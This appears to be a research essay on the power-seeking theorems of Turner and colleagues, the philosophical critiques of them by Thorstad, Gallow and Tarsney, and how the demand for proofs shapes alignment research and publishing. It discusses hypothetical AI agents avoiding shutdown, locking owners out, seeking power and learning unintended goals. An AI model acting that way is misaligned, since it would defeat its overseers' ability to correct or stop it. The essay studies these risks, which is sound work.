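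Thorstad considers two ways to argue from the theorems to catastrophe. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take everything it can so that people cannot close them. He replies that getting rid of people can also close options, and that an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second relies on the ordinary meaning of "power". But in the theorems, an agent with more POWER is only better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and those could include saving whales.

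The strongest link between shutdown and control, which Thorstad mentions in passing, is that an agent might see disempowering people as the only way to prevent shutdown. Suppose the household robot can reach the kitchen and the garden only by locking its owner out for good. Four of the six orderings still favour not pressing the button, but only because the model treats a house with the owner locked out as one more state whose reward is as likely to be high as low. Whether a robot would lock its owner out depends on how heavily its goal penalizes harming the owner, and the theorem includes no assumption about that.

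### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that there may be an easy fix. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, its futures contain a relabelled copy of the futures in the rest of the environment, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

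In the robot's house, pressing the button could lead to Dreamland instead of the off state. For a patient robot whose rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the chance that the best final state lies in Dreamland equals Dreamland's share of all final states.

| States in Dreamland | Final states in total | Reward functions that favour Dreamland |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary off state) | 3 | 33% |
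| 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 60% |
| 8 | 10 | 80% |
| 18 | 20 | 90% |

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers can avoid the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but it abandons the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

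Defenders can reply without giving up the counting argument. A robot that stays on could presumably count sheep in the kitchen or the garden too. If there are three sheep-counting states in Dreamland and three in each room, six of the nine final states are outside Dreamland, so two thirds of reward functions again favour staying on. The fraction is the same if the robot does not care which sheep it counts. Most reward functions would favour Dreamland only if it offered more options than the robot has outside it, and Dreamland would have to run on a computer in the outside world.

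This reply weakens the proposed fix, but it doesn't justify the particular fraction. If the robot cares no more about the difference between the kitchen and the garden than about the difference between two sheep, only half of its possible goals favour staying on. Calculating a fraction therefore requires an assumption about the agent's goals, namely which differences matter to it.

### Shuffled goals and trained goals

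Thorstad's third objection is that we can learn little about the goal an agent has from facts about shuffled goals. If the household robot values the off state at 10, the kitchen at 5 and the garden at 0, it presses the button. It would wait under four of the six shuffled versions of its goal, but it doesn't have any of those four goals.

He takes the natural reading to be that such a robot is lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other goals. He answers with his own values, which are 1 for helping an old lady across the street and −100 for robbing her. Swapping these numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have become that person. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, the four values have 24 arrangements, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. Adding these options raises the share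 of arrangements that favour crime from a half to three quarters, but it hardly makes him more likely to have become a criminal.

This is the most damaging of the three objections because it applies even where the theorem's conditions hold. Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar's later theorem partly answers the objection by counting only goals that fit the agent's training, but it still treats those goals as equally likely.

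Thorstad's comparison has its own weakness, because we know from experience that people raised in similar ways tend to end up with similar values about robbing old ladies, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent machines. He argues that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. To support his view of current systems' moral abilities, he describes asking GPT-4o to imagine curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. One answer in a conversation shows that a model can state the moral objection, but it is weak evidence about how an agent would act during a long task.

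Thorstad also gives examples of learned goals that went wrong, including an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Its goal was very close to what the designers wanted, unlike most shuffled versions of a goal. This supports his view that shuffling is a poor model of how training fails, but it also shows that a goal close to the intended one can still cause trouble.

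The objections had changed since an earlier version. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) listed five, including a "wise fool problem": the theorems treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider inadequate even for human thought. This objection is weaker than the other three. An optimal policy describes the best possible behaviour in an environment, whatever kind of mind produces it, so the model does not make the agent stupid. The model does give the agent a goal that ignores moral reasons unless the rewards include them, which is close to the objection about shuffled goals.

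### A superintelligence with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts from Bostrom's premise that intelligence places no limits on an agent's goals and asks what follows. The agent, Sia, has a desire function that assigns a number to every way the world could be. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that her desires are a random sample from all possible desires. This means that every world has the same expected value, that a world's value is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it, and that the values of different worlds are independent.

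Gallow also lets Sia care about her own choices. If she wants to calculate digits of π, she may prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to take over the world, even if taking over would let her calculate more later. Turner's model has less room for such a preference, because its rewards depend only on the state.

Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in any one-off choice between two. With three or more acts, she is biased towards those that leave less to chance. If her desires follow a normal distribution and the acts have one, two and four equally likely outcomes, the chances that she chooses them are about 38, 33 and 29 percent. This bias comes from the same averaging that made certain death attractive in the Pac-Man example.

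When Sia makes a series of choices, Gallow finds two further biases, towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. The second bias matches the theorems, since rolling into the hall gives the household robot more choices than pressing the button. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, new technology or resources. Staying alive often leaves more choices, but it can also leave more to chance, especially for an agent whose effects on the world are hard to predict.

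Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Gallow also notes that the premise of random desires is open to doubt, because an AI system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any one of the countless alternatives. Gallow confirms only one item on Bostrom's list, the bias towards keeping one's desires, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even that, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

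### When more power is the better bet

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by Christian Tarsney, is the most favourable formal treatment by a philosopher. Its agents maximize expected utility in finite decision trees. Their utility functions come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and almost never makes an agent indifferent to everything. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries (lists of outcomes with their probabilities) it can bring about.

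If one option makes available every lottery that a second option does, and at least one more, a random agent is more than 50 percent likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the second's set of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney applies this to survival. A living agent can usually stay idle, as a dead one must, so survival adds lotteries and takes none away. This depends on the idealization that an idle living agent affects the world exactly as a dead one does.

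Real choices seldom fit that pattern, so Tarsney also compares sets of lotteries after relabelling the outcomes, much as the theorems do. If one option's set contains a relabelled copy of the other's entirely in its interior, a random agent is again more likely to choose the option with the containing set. If the copy touches the boundary of that set, the agent may be equally likely to choose either option.

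Tarsney shows that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what random agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it favour one outcome, giving that outcome probability 1/2 and the rest 1/6 each.

| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
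|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the option that protects it from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers the option with a better chance at the best outcome. Neither option gives more power in a sense that suits both agents, so predicting the choice requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

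These limits matter less when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Every agent with some preference among outcomes finds that attractive. Suppose such power is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the agent expects 0.2 if it does not try. Trying then has the higher expected value if the chance of failure is below 80 percent. If the agent already expects 0.9, that chance must be below 10 percent. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict much about agents with a realistic chance of dominating the world, and perhaps little about agents surrounded by strong rivals.

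Tarsney agrees with Thorstad that seeking power need not mean taking it from others. If a group of friends all like mushrooms on their pizza, but each would accept any topping the others suggested, each has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and will not defer, they are at least partly competing for power. Tarsney leaves open when this makes disempowering others a common means to other goals. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, but notes that a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

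### Turner's defence

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" never claimed the conclusion that Thorstad finds unproven. Its June 2021 version cautions that the results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power. On this reading, the theorems show only that certain assumptions are sufficient for a tendency to seek power, and critics can then argue about whether real systems meet those assumptions.

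Turner has since taken the same position against people on his own side of the debate. Some alignment researchers hold that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans, not about AI psychology. They claim that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal would very probably kill everyone, whoever carried it out.

Turner answers that this is a different claim. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals favour similar actions, while these researchers claim that most plans that succeed at a hard task are dangerous. Both claims depend on how an AI chooses, which is what he means by its psychology. Sampling plans at random is an assumption about how the AI chooses. Reality determines which plans are available and how much success an AI gives up by using only safe ones. Suppose the best dangerous plan has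 a 90 percent chance of success and the best safe plan 70 percent. An AI that cares only about success picks the dangerous plan, and one that refuses to harm people accepts the lower chance.

He applies this to his own work, writing that the 2022 theorems hold only for decision-makers that turn goals into plans in certain ways. He thinks some realistic decision-makers might qualify, but does not claim to have shown it.

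This defence saves the theorems by conceding much of Thorstad's point. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs more substantive assumptions about how agents learn and what they want, and Turner agrees that such assumptions are necessary. They may still disagree about how likely the dangerous assumptions are to be true. Turner allows that a weaker conjecture could be true, namely that training an AI very hard for success produces by default a system that picks dangerous plans. This conjecture is about training, so evidence for it would have to come mainly from experiments.

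### Who objected, and when

Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of situations" is too vague to settle whether a one-way street counts. Turner's conditions are precise enough that he could name the one the street violated. Thorstad could build Dreamland because the theorem compares sets of futures, and the critic could exploit random ghosts because the proof needs an exact copy. Thorstad's remark that wanting money does not make him a bank robber didn't need a formal target, though, and works just as well against Bostrom's prose.

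The critic had to work hard to be this precise, counting about 19 non-trivial definitions in the paper. The critic also believed that a prominent sceptic of AI risk had mistaken an earlier version for a formalization of Bostrom's whole thesis. Turner had since talked to the sceptic about the newer results and their limits. So formal statements let a determined reader find the exact point of disagreement, but they also make it easier for a less patient reader to overestimate the results.

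The forum critic could have affected the final text, because the exchange took place before NeurIPS accepted the paper. The philosophers responded later. Gallow (2023) posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on the Alignment Forum for feedback in June 2023, about 18 months after the conference. Thorstad's working paper followed in November 2024 and Tarsney's paper in June 2025. The NeurIPS referees may have raised some of the same points, but the public criticism of how well the theorems support the argument came from a forum and from philosophers, who had years to work on it, unlike conference referees.

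## Does the demand for proof decide which questions get asked?

Thorstad's most damaging objection was that we can learn little about trained goals from shuffled ones. Without shuffling, though, Turner and colleagues would have had nothing to count, and so no theorem. The selection argument generalizes from cases like this. If a theorem helps a paper get accepted, authors will prefer questions that lead to theorems and assumptions that make those theorems provable, such as a finite set of states, an optimal agent or a prior that both players know. They will leave the rest of the informal argument out of the model, and later researchers will build on that model.

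The demand for proof can steer researchers away from a question before anyone submits a paper on it. Suppose a theorem doubles a paper's chance of acceptance from 25 to 50 percent, and a researcher can work on either of two alignment questions, only one of which leads to a theorem. She gets twice as many papers accepted if she always chooses that one. She will choose the other only if she thinks a paper about it is worth more than twice as much. If she doesn't, that paper is never written, so a study of rejected papers won't find it.

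Some of the pressure to ask questions that suit proofs comes from mathematics itself, because a proof needs assumptions simple enough to reason with, even if its author never submits it anywhere. Turner's account of how the power-seeking paper began fits this explanation better than a wish to please referees. On AXRP, Filan's podcast, he traced the paper to his earlier work on side effects. In that work, a robot has an incomplete goal, such as crossing a room, and is penalized for changing its ability to achieve other, randomly generated goals. In one experiment, it could shove a box into a corner, where the box would be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path around it. The penalty favored the longer path.

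An agent that kept its options open for random goals also seemed to keep them open for the goal people had in mind. Turner said that he had no formal explanation for this in 2019, and that he wrote the second paper to find one. His method therefore used random reward functions before he had any theorem about power.

### Mathiness and the formalism trap

Critics in economics and machine learning have described several ways mathematics can distort an argument. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer coined "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols without linking them tightly. His example of a tight link is Robert Solow's growth theory, where "capital" refers to a variable in the equations, a figure in the national accounts and machines that anyone can see. His example of a loose link is a paper that adds an input called "location" to production.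 Location has no unit of measurement, and its supply is proportional to the number of residents, so Romer asks whether a 70-year-old retiree supplies as much of it as a 5-year-old.

Another of his examples concerns the order in which two limits are taken. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll treated an economy in which new knowledge arrives extremely rarely as observationally equivalent to one that has no shortage of it. Both eventually reach the same growth rate. But if the knowledge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives within a century is only about 1 percent, so someone measuring growth then would almost certainly see a difference.

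The power-seeking theorems also depend on whether patience or corridor length is fixed first. For a corridor of any length, a sufficiently patient robot will walk down it to avoid shutdown. But for a robot with any fixed degree of patience, a long enough corridor makes the rooms at the end nearly worthless. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of an immediate one. Turner and colleagues state the condition on patience, so their theorem is not mathiness in Romer's sense, but a claim that agents will avoid shutdown comes much closer to it if it omits that condition.

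Romer worried most that readers who cannot tell mathiness from real theory will discount every paper that contains symbols and eventually stop checking any of them. Authors would then have no reason to do the hard work of real theory, and only mathiness, which takes little effort to produce, would be left. As evidence that this had begun, he cited a proof by Lucas that requires a certain ratio to be less than 1, although a formula on the same page implies that it is greater than 1. Romer regarded this as an ordinary slip, but it troubled him that no colleague, referee or editor caught it before publication.

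His evidence is a handful of papers, most of them from the opposing side of a dispute between his own theory and its rivals. Economists also had good reason to use mathematics. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*, a round-up of the debate, reports that Paul Samuelson introduced equations to replace long books that often contradicted themselves.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, applied Romer's term to their own field. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague told him that his paper needed more equations. The colleague did not approve of this, but thought that reviewers tended to see equations as a sign of depth, even when the equations were hard to decipher. Lipton and Steinhardt also describe "spurious theorems", which authors add to a paper but which do not support its main claims. Their examples include one of Steinhardt's own and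 one in the paper that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks. The Adam theorem is about convergence on a class of simple problems that were not the paper's main subject, and other researchers later found that its proof was wrong.

A spurious theorem harms a field's choice of questions less than the selection argument implies. Researchers used Adam because it worked in experiments, and would have used it without the theorem. The propositions that Chan called "proof of work" were similar additions. In the power-seeking papers, by contrast, the theorem is the main result, so its assumptions determine what the paper is about.

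Lipton and Steinhardt took their examples from their own work and that of established researchers, to avoid embarrassing junior colleagues, so the examples show that the practice exists but not how common it is. They label their account of its causes as speculation. The advice Lipton received is the most direct evidence about referees, but like Chan's and Hadfield-Menell's recollections, it is evidence of what authors believe referees want.

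The version closest to the worry about alignment comes from research on fairness. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe a "formalism trap", the mistake of treating a mathematical definition as if it captured the full meaning of a social concept. American regulators have a rule of thumb that a hiring test deserves scrutiny if one group's success rate is below 80 percent of another's. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 70 percent. Researchers turned this rule into a formal measure and named it after the legal doctrine of disparate impact. In court, the ratio is only the first step. The employer can reply that the test is necessary for the job, and the other side can then point to an equally good test that discriminates less. The formal measure depends only on outcomes, so it leaves out both of these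 arguments.

Selbst and colleagues also argue that mathematics cannot choose between conflicting definitions. Their example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Journalists called it unfair because its error rates differed between groups, and its makers called it fair because it was equally accurate for both. Both can be right. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60 percent of those who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. It then wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend (40 percent) and 8 of the 80 in the second (10 percent).

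So the two definitions conflict whenever the groups differ in this way, and it takes arithmetic to see the conflict. Selbst and colleagues argue from such examples and did not measure how often researchers fall into the trap. They acknowledge that many researchers in the field know what the definitions leave out. They call most of the individual papers excellent on their own terms, but object to what the field as a whole comes to treat as the problem.

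### A simplification or a different phenomenon

Richard Ngo made a similar complaint against Turner in an online forum discussion. Ngo thought it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The optimal policy for a human, he wrote, would be the best arrangement of neurons for reproductive fitness. Such a person would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, and we learn nothing useful from this about how people behave.

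Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually. In a footnote he admitted that the proofs cover tabular methods, which store a separate entry for every state, and that nobody uses these for serious applications. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, so no table can cover it, and an agent in that world has to generalize from the few states it has seen. Ngo argued that an optimal policy involves no generalizing, and compared it to a cheat sheet, which happens to resemble skill only when the task is very simple.

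Turner invoked the joke about physicists who model a cow as a sphere. He argued that somebody who starts with the sphere and then asks which differences from a real cow matter will do better than somebody who refuses to think about spheres. He also said that optimal behaviour is "strictly easier" to theorize about than nearly optimal behaviour. Since he gave tractability as a reason for assuming optimality, this is good evidence for the part of the selection argument that concerns mathematics.

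Ngo answered that studying some simple models leaves people understanding less than before, and that Turner had not shown his model was useful. He thought optimal policies were a model of something other than intelligent behaviour, rather than an inaccurate model of it.

Turner then offered his best argument, which does not require the agent to be optimal. He didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was sure Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. Similarly, nobody can say what a very capable agent will do, but we can rule out plans that even we can see are bad for its goal. For most goals, these include plans that lead to the agent being switched off.

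He contrasted this with a bad argument. Suppose the laws of physics granted unlimited power to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions. Performing it would be optimal for nearly every goal, but we couldn't use this to predict what a real agent would do, because the agent would never find the series. So real agents share a tendency of optimal policies only if it depends on options they can find. If the household robot knows about the kitchen but has never discovered the garden, it has one room to compare with the off state, and staying on is better for half of its possible goals instead of two thirds.

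Ngo also objected that trained agents pursue the goals they have learned, which may not look like reward functions at all. Neural networks might be good at learning rules and bad at learning to plan. A household robot that has learned the rule "go to the kitchen at eight" is not weighing outcomes, so it has no reason to avoid the off button. Turner agreed that this mattered, but remained "highly skeptical" that an idealized theory makes people reason worse.

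He later added a note to the discussion, writing that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening to him was "a serious error" that had made his own work "way less impactful". He still found the theorems interesting, but as results about the goals that an agent represents internally and plans with, not about optimal policies for a reward function.

His argument that simple cases should come first holds up fairly well despite this concession. The 2022 theorem dropped the assumption of optimality after Turner and Tadepalli noticed that the 2021 proof hardly used it, which would have been difficult to notice without a proof to inspect. The simple case did lead to a somewhat more realistic one. But the 2022 theorem still does not show which goals, or which rules, training will produce. Turner regrets the years he spent on the simple case, which helped little with that question.

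### Claims that resisted a theorem

If referees' demand for theorems decides which questions get asked, claims without a tractable model should reach the main conferences late or in a reduced form. A good test is the claim that training can give an agent a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. An MDP can represent both goals, but which one a neural network learns depends on the network and the details of its training, which the MDP leaves out. We could assume that the two goals are equally likely, but only an experiment could show which one the agent had learned.

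The claim did reach a main conference, in the prose paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. That was years after the off-switch game, as the selection argument predicts. But few trained agents were available to cite in 2016, so a lack of evidence explains the delay equally well. Krakovna and Kramar did not publish their theorem about learned goals until 2023.

That theorem and more recent ones gave up part of the informal claim in exchange for a proof.

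| Paper | Informal claim | Assumption that made it provable | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and Kramar (2023) | A trained agent may have learned a goal that makes it avoid shutdown | Training picks at random among the goals that fit | Training's preference for some goals over others |
| *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) | No single objective makes an agent accept correction everywhere | In some environment, the agent can permanently rewire its reward to a very high constant | How often a real system would have such an option |
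| *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) | Most agents would seek power | A random utility function treats all outcomes alike | The goals that people would actually train into a system |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026) | An assistant can learn what a person wants while helping her | She follows a prescribed algorithm, and the assistant sees the true reward every round | A person who decides for herself, and rewards that nobody can observe |

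In three of the four cases, the assumption replaces the part of the informal argument that people disagree about most, which is either what the agent wants or how people reveal what they want. The result about correction loses the least of the informal argument, because an author can refute a universal guarantee with a single environment and may pick the most convenient one. Simple models are therefore much better at showing that a safety method can fail than at showing that a danger is likely.

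Tarsney, who wrote the third paper, and Gallow are philosophers who assumed random desires. Neither had to please machine learning referees, yet both chose the assumption that makes the probabilities computable. This suggests that much of the drift toward convenient assumptions comes from deciding to prove something, and that conferences would not remove it by asking for fewer theorems.

### Venues that accept arguments without theorems

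Conferences have begun to look for things other than proof in alignment papers. For its January 2026 conference, AAAI (2025) opened a special track on AI alignment with its own review criteria: relevance to alignment, engagement with earlier alignment work, novelty of method or analysis, and quality of evaluation. None of these requires a theorem. The track's topics include controlling systems that surpass human intelligence. Hadfield-Menell, one of the three chairs, recalls that his own motive for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning would not have passed peer review in 2015.

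The evaluation criterion, which is whether authors have evaluated a method or approach sufficiently to prove its usefulness for alignment, could have its own selection effect. Authors can meet it more easily with a method they can test on current models than with an argument about machines that do not exist yet, so they might drift toward what they can measure instead of what they can prove.

Position papers are the more obvious route for an argument in prose. ICML opened a track for them in 2024. Wagstaff (2023), in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, told authors that a paper should clearly state a position on a machine learning topic, such as an argument for or against a research priority. NeurIPS followed with a pilot in 2025, which received 657 submissions. It rejected 140 of them (21 percent) without a full review, mostly for not meeting the standards in its call. It accepted 40,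 or about 6 percent, a much lower acceptance rate than the main track's.

The definition of a position paper also excluded some alignment arguments, at least at first. In its 2025 call, NeurIPS asked for arguments about what should be done, generally from a "meta-level perspective" on the whole field. Omohundro's claim that a chess robot would resist being turned off is about what a machine would do, so he would have had to recast it as advice to researchers. The 2026 rules look broader. NeurIPS (2026) gives "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society", a claim about the world, as an example of a suitable topic, and says it now puts more weight on how well authors argue their position. NeurIPS still judges these papers on novelty, rigour and significance, but accepts a wider range of methods than in its other tracks.

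The founders of the new Alignment Journal argue that machine learning conferences put too much emphasis on short-term capabilities and too little on long-term conceptual understanding, and that conference referees are rushed and weakly motivated. They intend to pay referees, probably between $500 and $2,000 per paper. For each accepted paper, a referee will also write a public abstract that includes the paper's weaknesses and caveats. Readers of the 2022 power-seeking paper might have learned from such an abstract about the symmetry condition that the paper's own abstract left out.

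The Alignment Journal has started inviting selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It accepts theorems, impossibility results, formal frameworks and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Thorstad's argument from his own values would probably qualify, because if it fails, a reader can identify the exact step that fails. Bostrom's original thesis might not, since its "wide range of situations" is too vague to test against the one-way street. The journal declines position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Its standard is therefore precision. A proof guarantees that the conclusion is precise, and prose can reach the same standard with more effort.

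The journal's editors come largely from the formal side of the field. The senior board includes Hadfield-Menell and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on provable guarantees for safe agents. The editors may favour theorems regardless of what the written scope allows, but the journal has no record of decisions yet that could show whether they do.

### When proofs become cheap

These changes are based on the assumption that theorems take a lot of work to prove, which is becoming less true. AI systems can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Some proofs in the alignment papers are also short, such as the one for a perfectly rational human in the off-switch game, which takes only a few lines.

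Checking is getting cheaper too. The Alignment Journal summarizes an experiment at AAAI's 2026 conference, where an AI system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 submissions, at less than $1 per paper. The reviews gave no score or recommendation. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated them above human reviews on six of nine quality measures, with one of their largest leads in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance. About 47 percent of the referees said the AI caught concerns a human would struggle to catch, 49 percent said it missed things a human would catch, and only 14 percent said it changed their evaluation.

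This division matches the difference between a valid proof and a model that fits the situation. A system like this could have caught the error in the draft that gave 91 percent where the arithmetic gives 51, or the missing assumption in Krakovna and Kramar's proof. The AI reviews did worst on questions of significance, such as whether shuffled goals resemble trained ones. Lean likewise can certify that four of the six orderings favour waiting, but not that the six orderings are the right thing to count.

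Conferences have mostly regulated uses of AI other than proving theorems. NeurIPS (2026) requires papers in its position track to be substantially written by people, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar changes, because it sees AI-written papers as an acute risk to peer review. ICML lets authors and referees choose between a policy that bans language models from reviewing and one that allows them for understanding a paper and polishing a review, but not for judging the paper. Neither rule covers how a referee should assess a theorem that an AI system proved. The NeurIPS rule prohibits a position paper whose argument a model wrote, but it doesn't apply to a model's theorem submitted to the main track.

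Referees valued theorems partly as a signal, since someone who proved something had probably thought hard about the problem. Suppose careful authors write half of all submissions, and that 60 percent of their submissions and 10 percent of the rest include a correct theorem. A referee who sees a correct theorem can then be about 86 percent confident that the author is careful. If AI systems raise the two rates to 95 and 90 percent, the same theorem justifies only 51 percent confidence, barely above the 50 percent the referee started with. A missing theorem would still lower the referee's confidence to about 33 percent, so authors would have good reason to keep adding theorems even though including one would barely raise it.

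A proof still establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, whoever or whatever wrote it. In Romer's account of bad theory, the market collapses because readers don't have time to check the mathematics. A machine check removes that work, but readers still have to compare the model with the world, which takes as long as before. If proofs become easy to produce and many more models appear, readers could give up on that comparison.

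Easier proofs could improve or worsen the choice of questions. Turner started with optimal agents because they were easier to theorize about, and Krakovna and Kramar assumed that training picks goals at random. An author with an AI system that proves hard theorems might first try a less convenient assumption, such as an agent that knows only some of its options or a training process that prefers simple goals. The models might then include some of what the table lists as lost, but not all of it, because nobody knows which assumption about training is correct and a better prover does not help with that.

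The same system could also make it easier for authors to find a model that gives the answer they want. "A wide range of goals" has many reasonable formal versions. If an author tries 20 of them and the conclusion holds in three, a paper about only those three would give a false impression even though all its proofs are valid. When each proof took months, few people could search like this. Referees could counter the problem by asking authors which other models they tried and what happened. The Alignment Journal invites papers about formalizations that failed, provided their authors can explain why.
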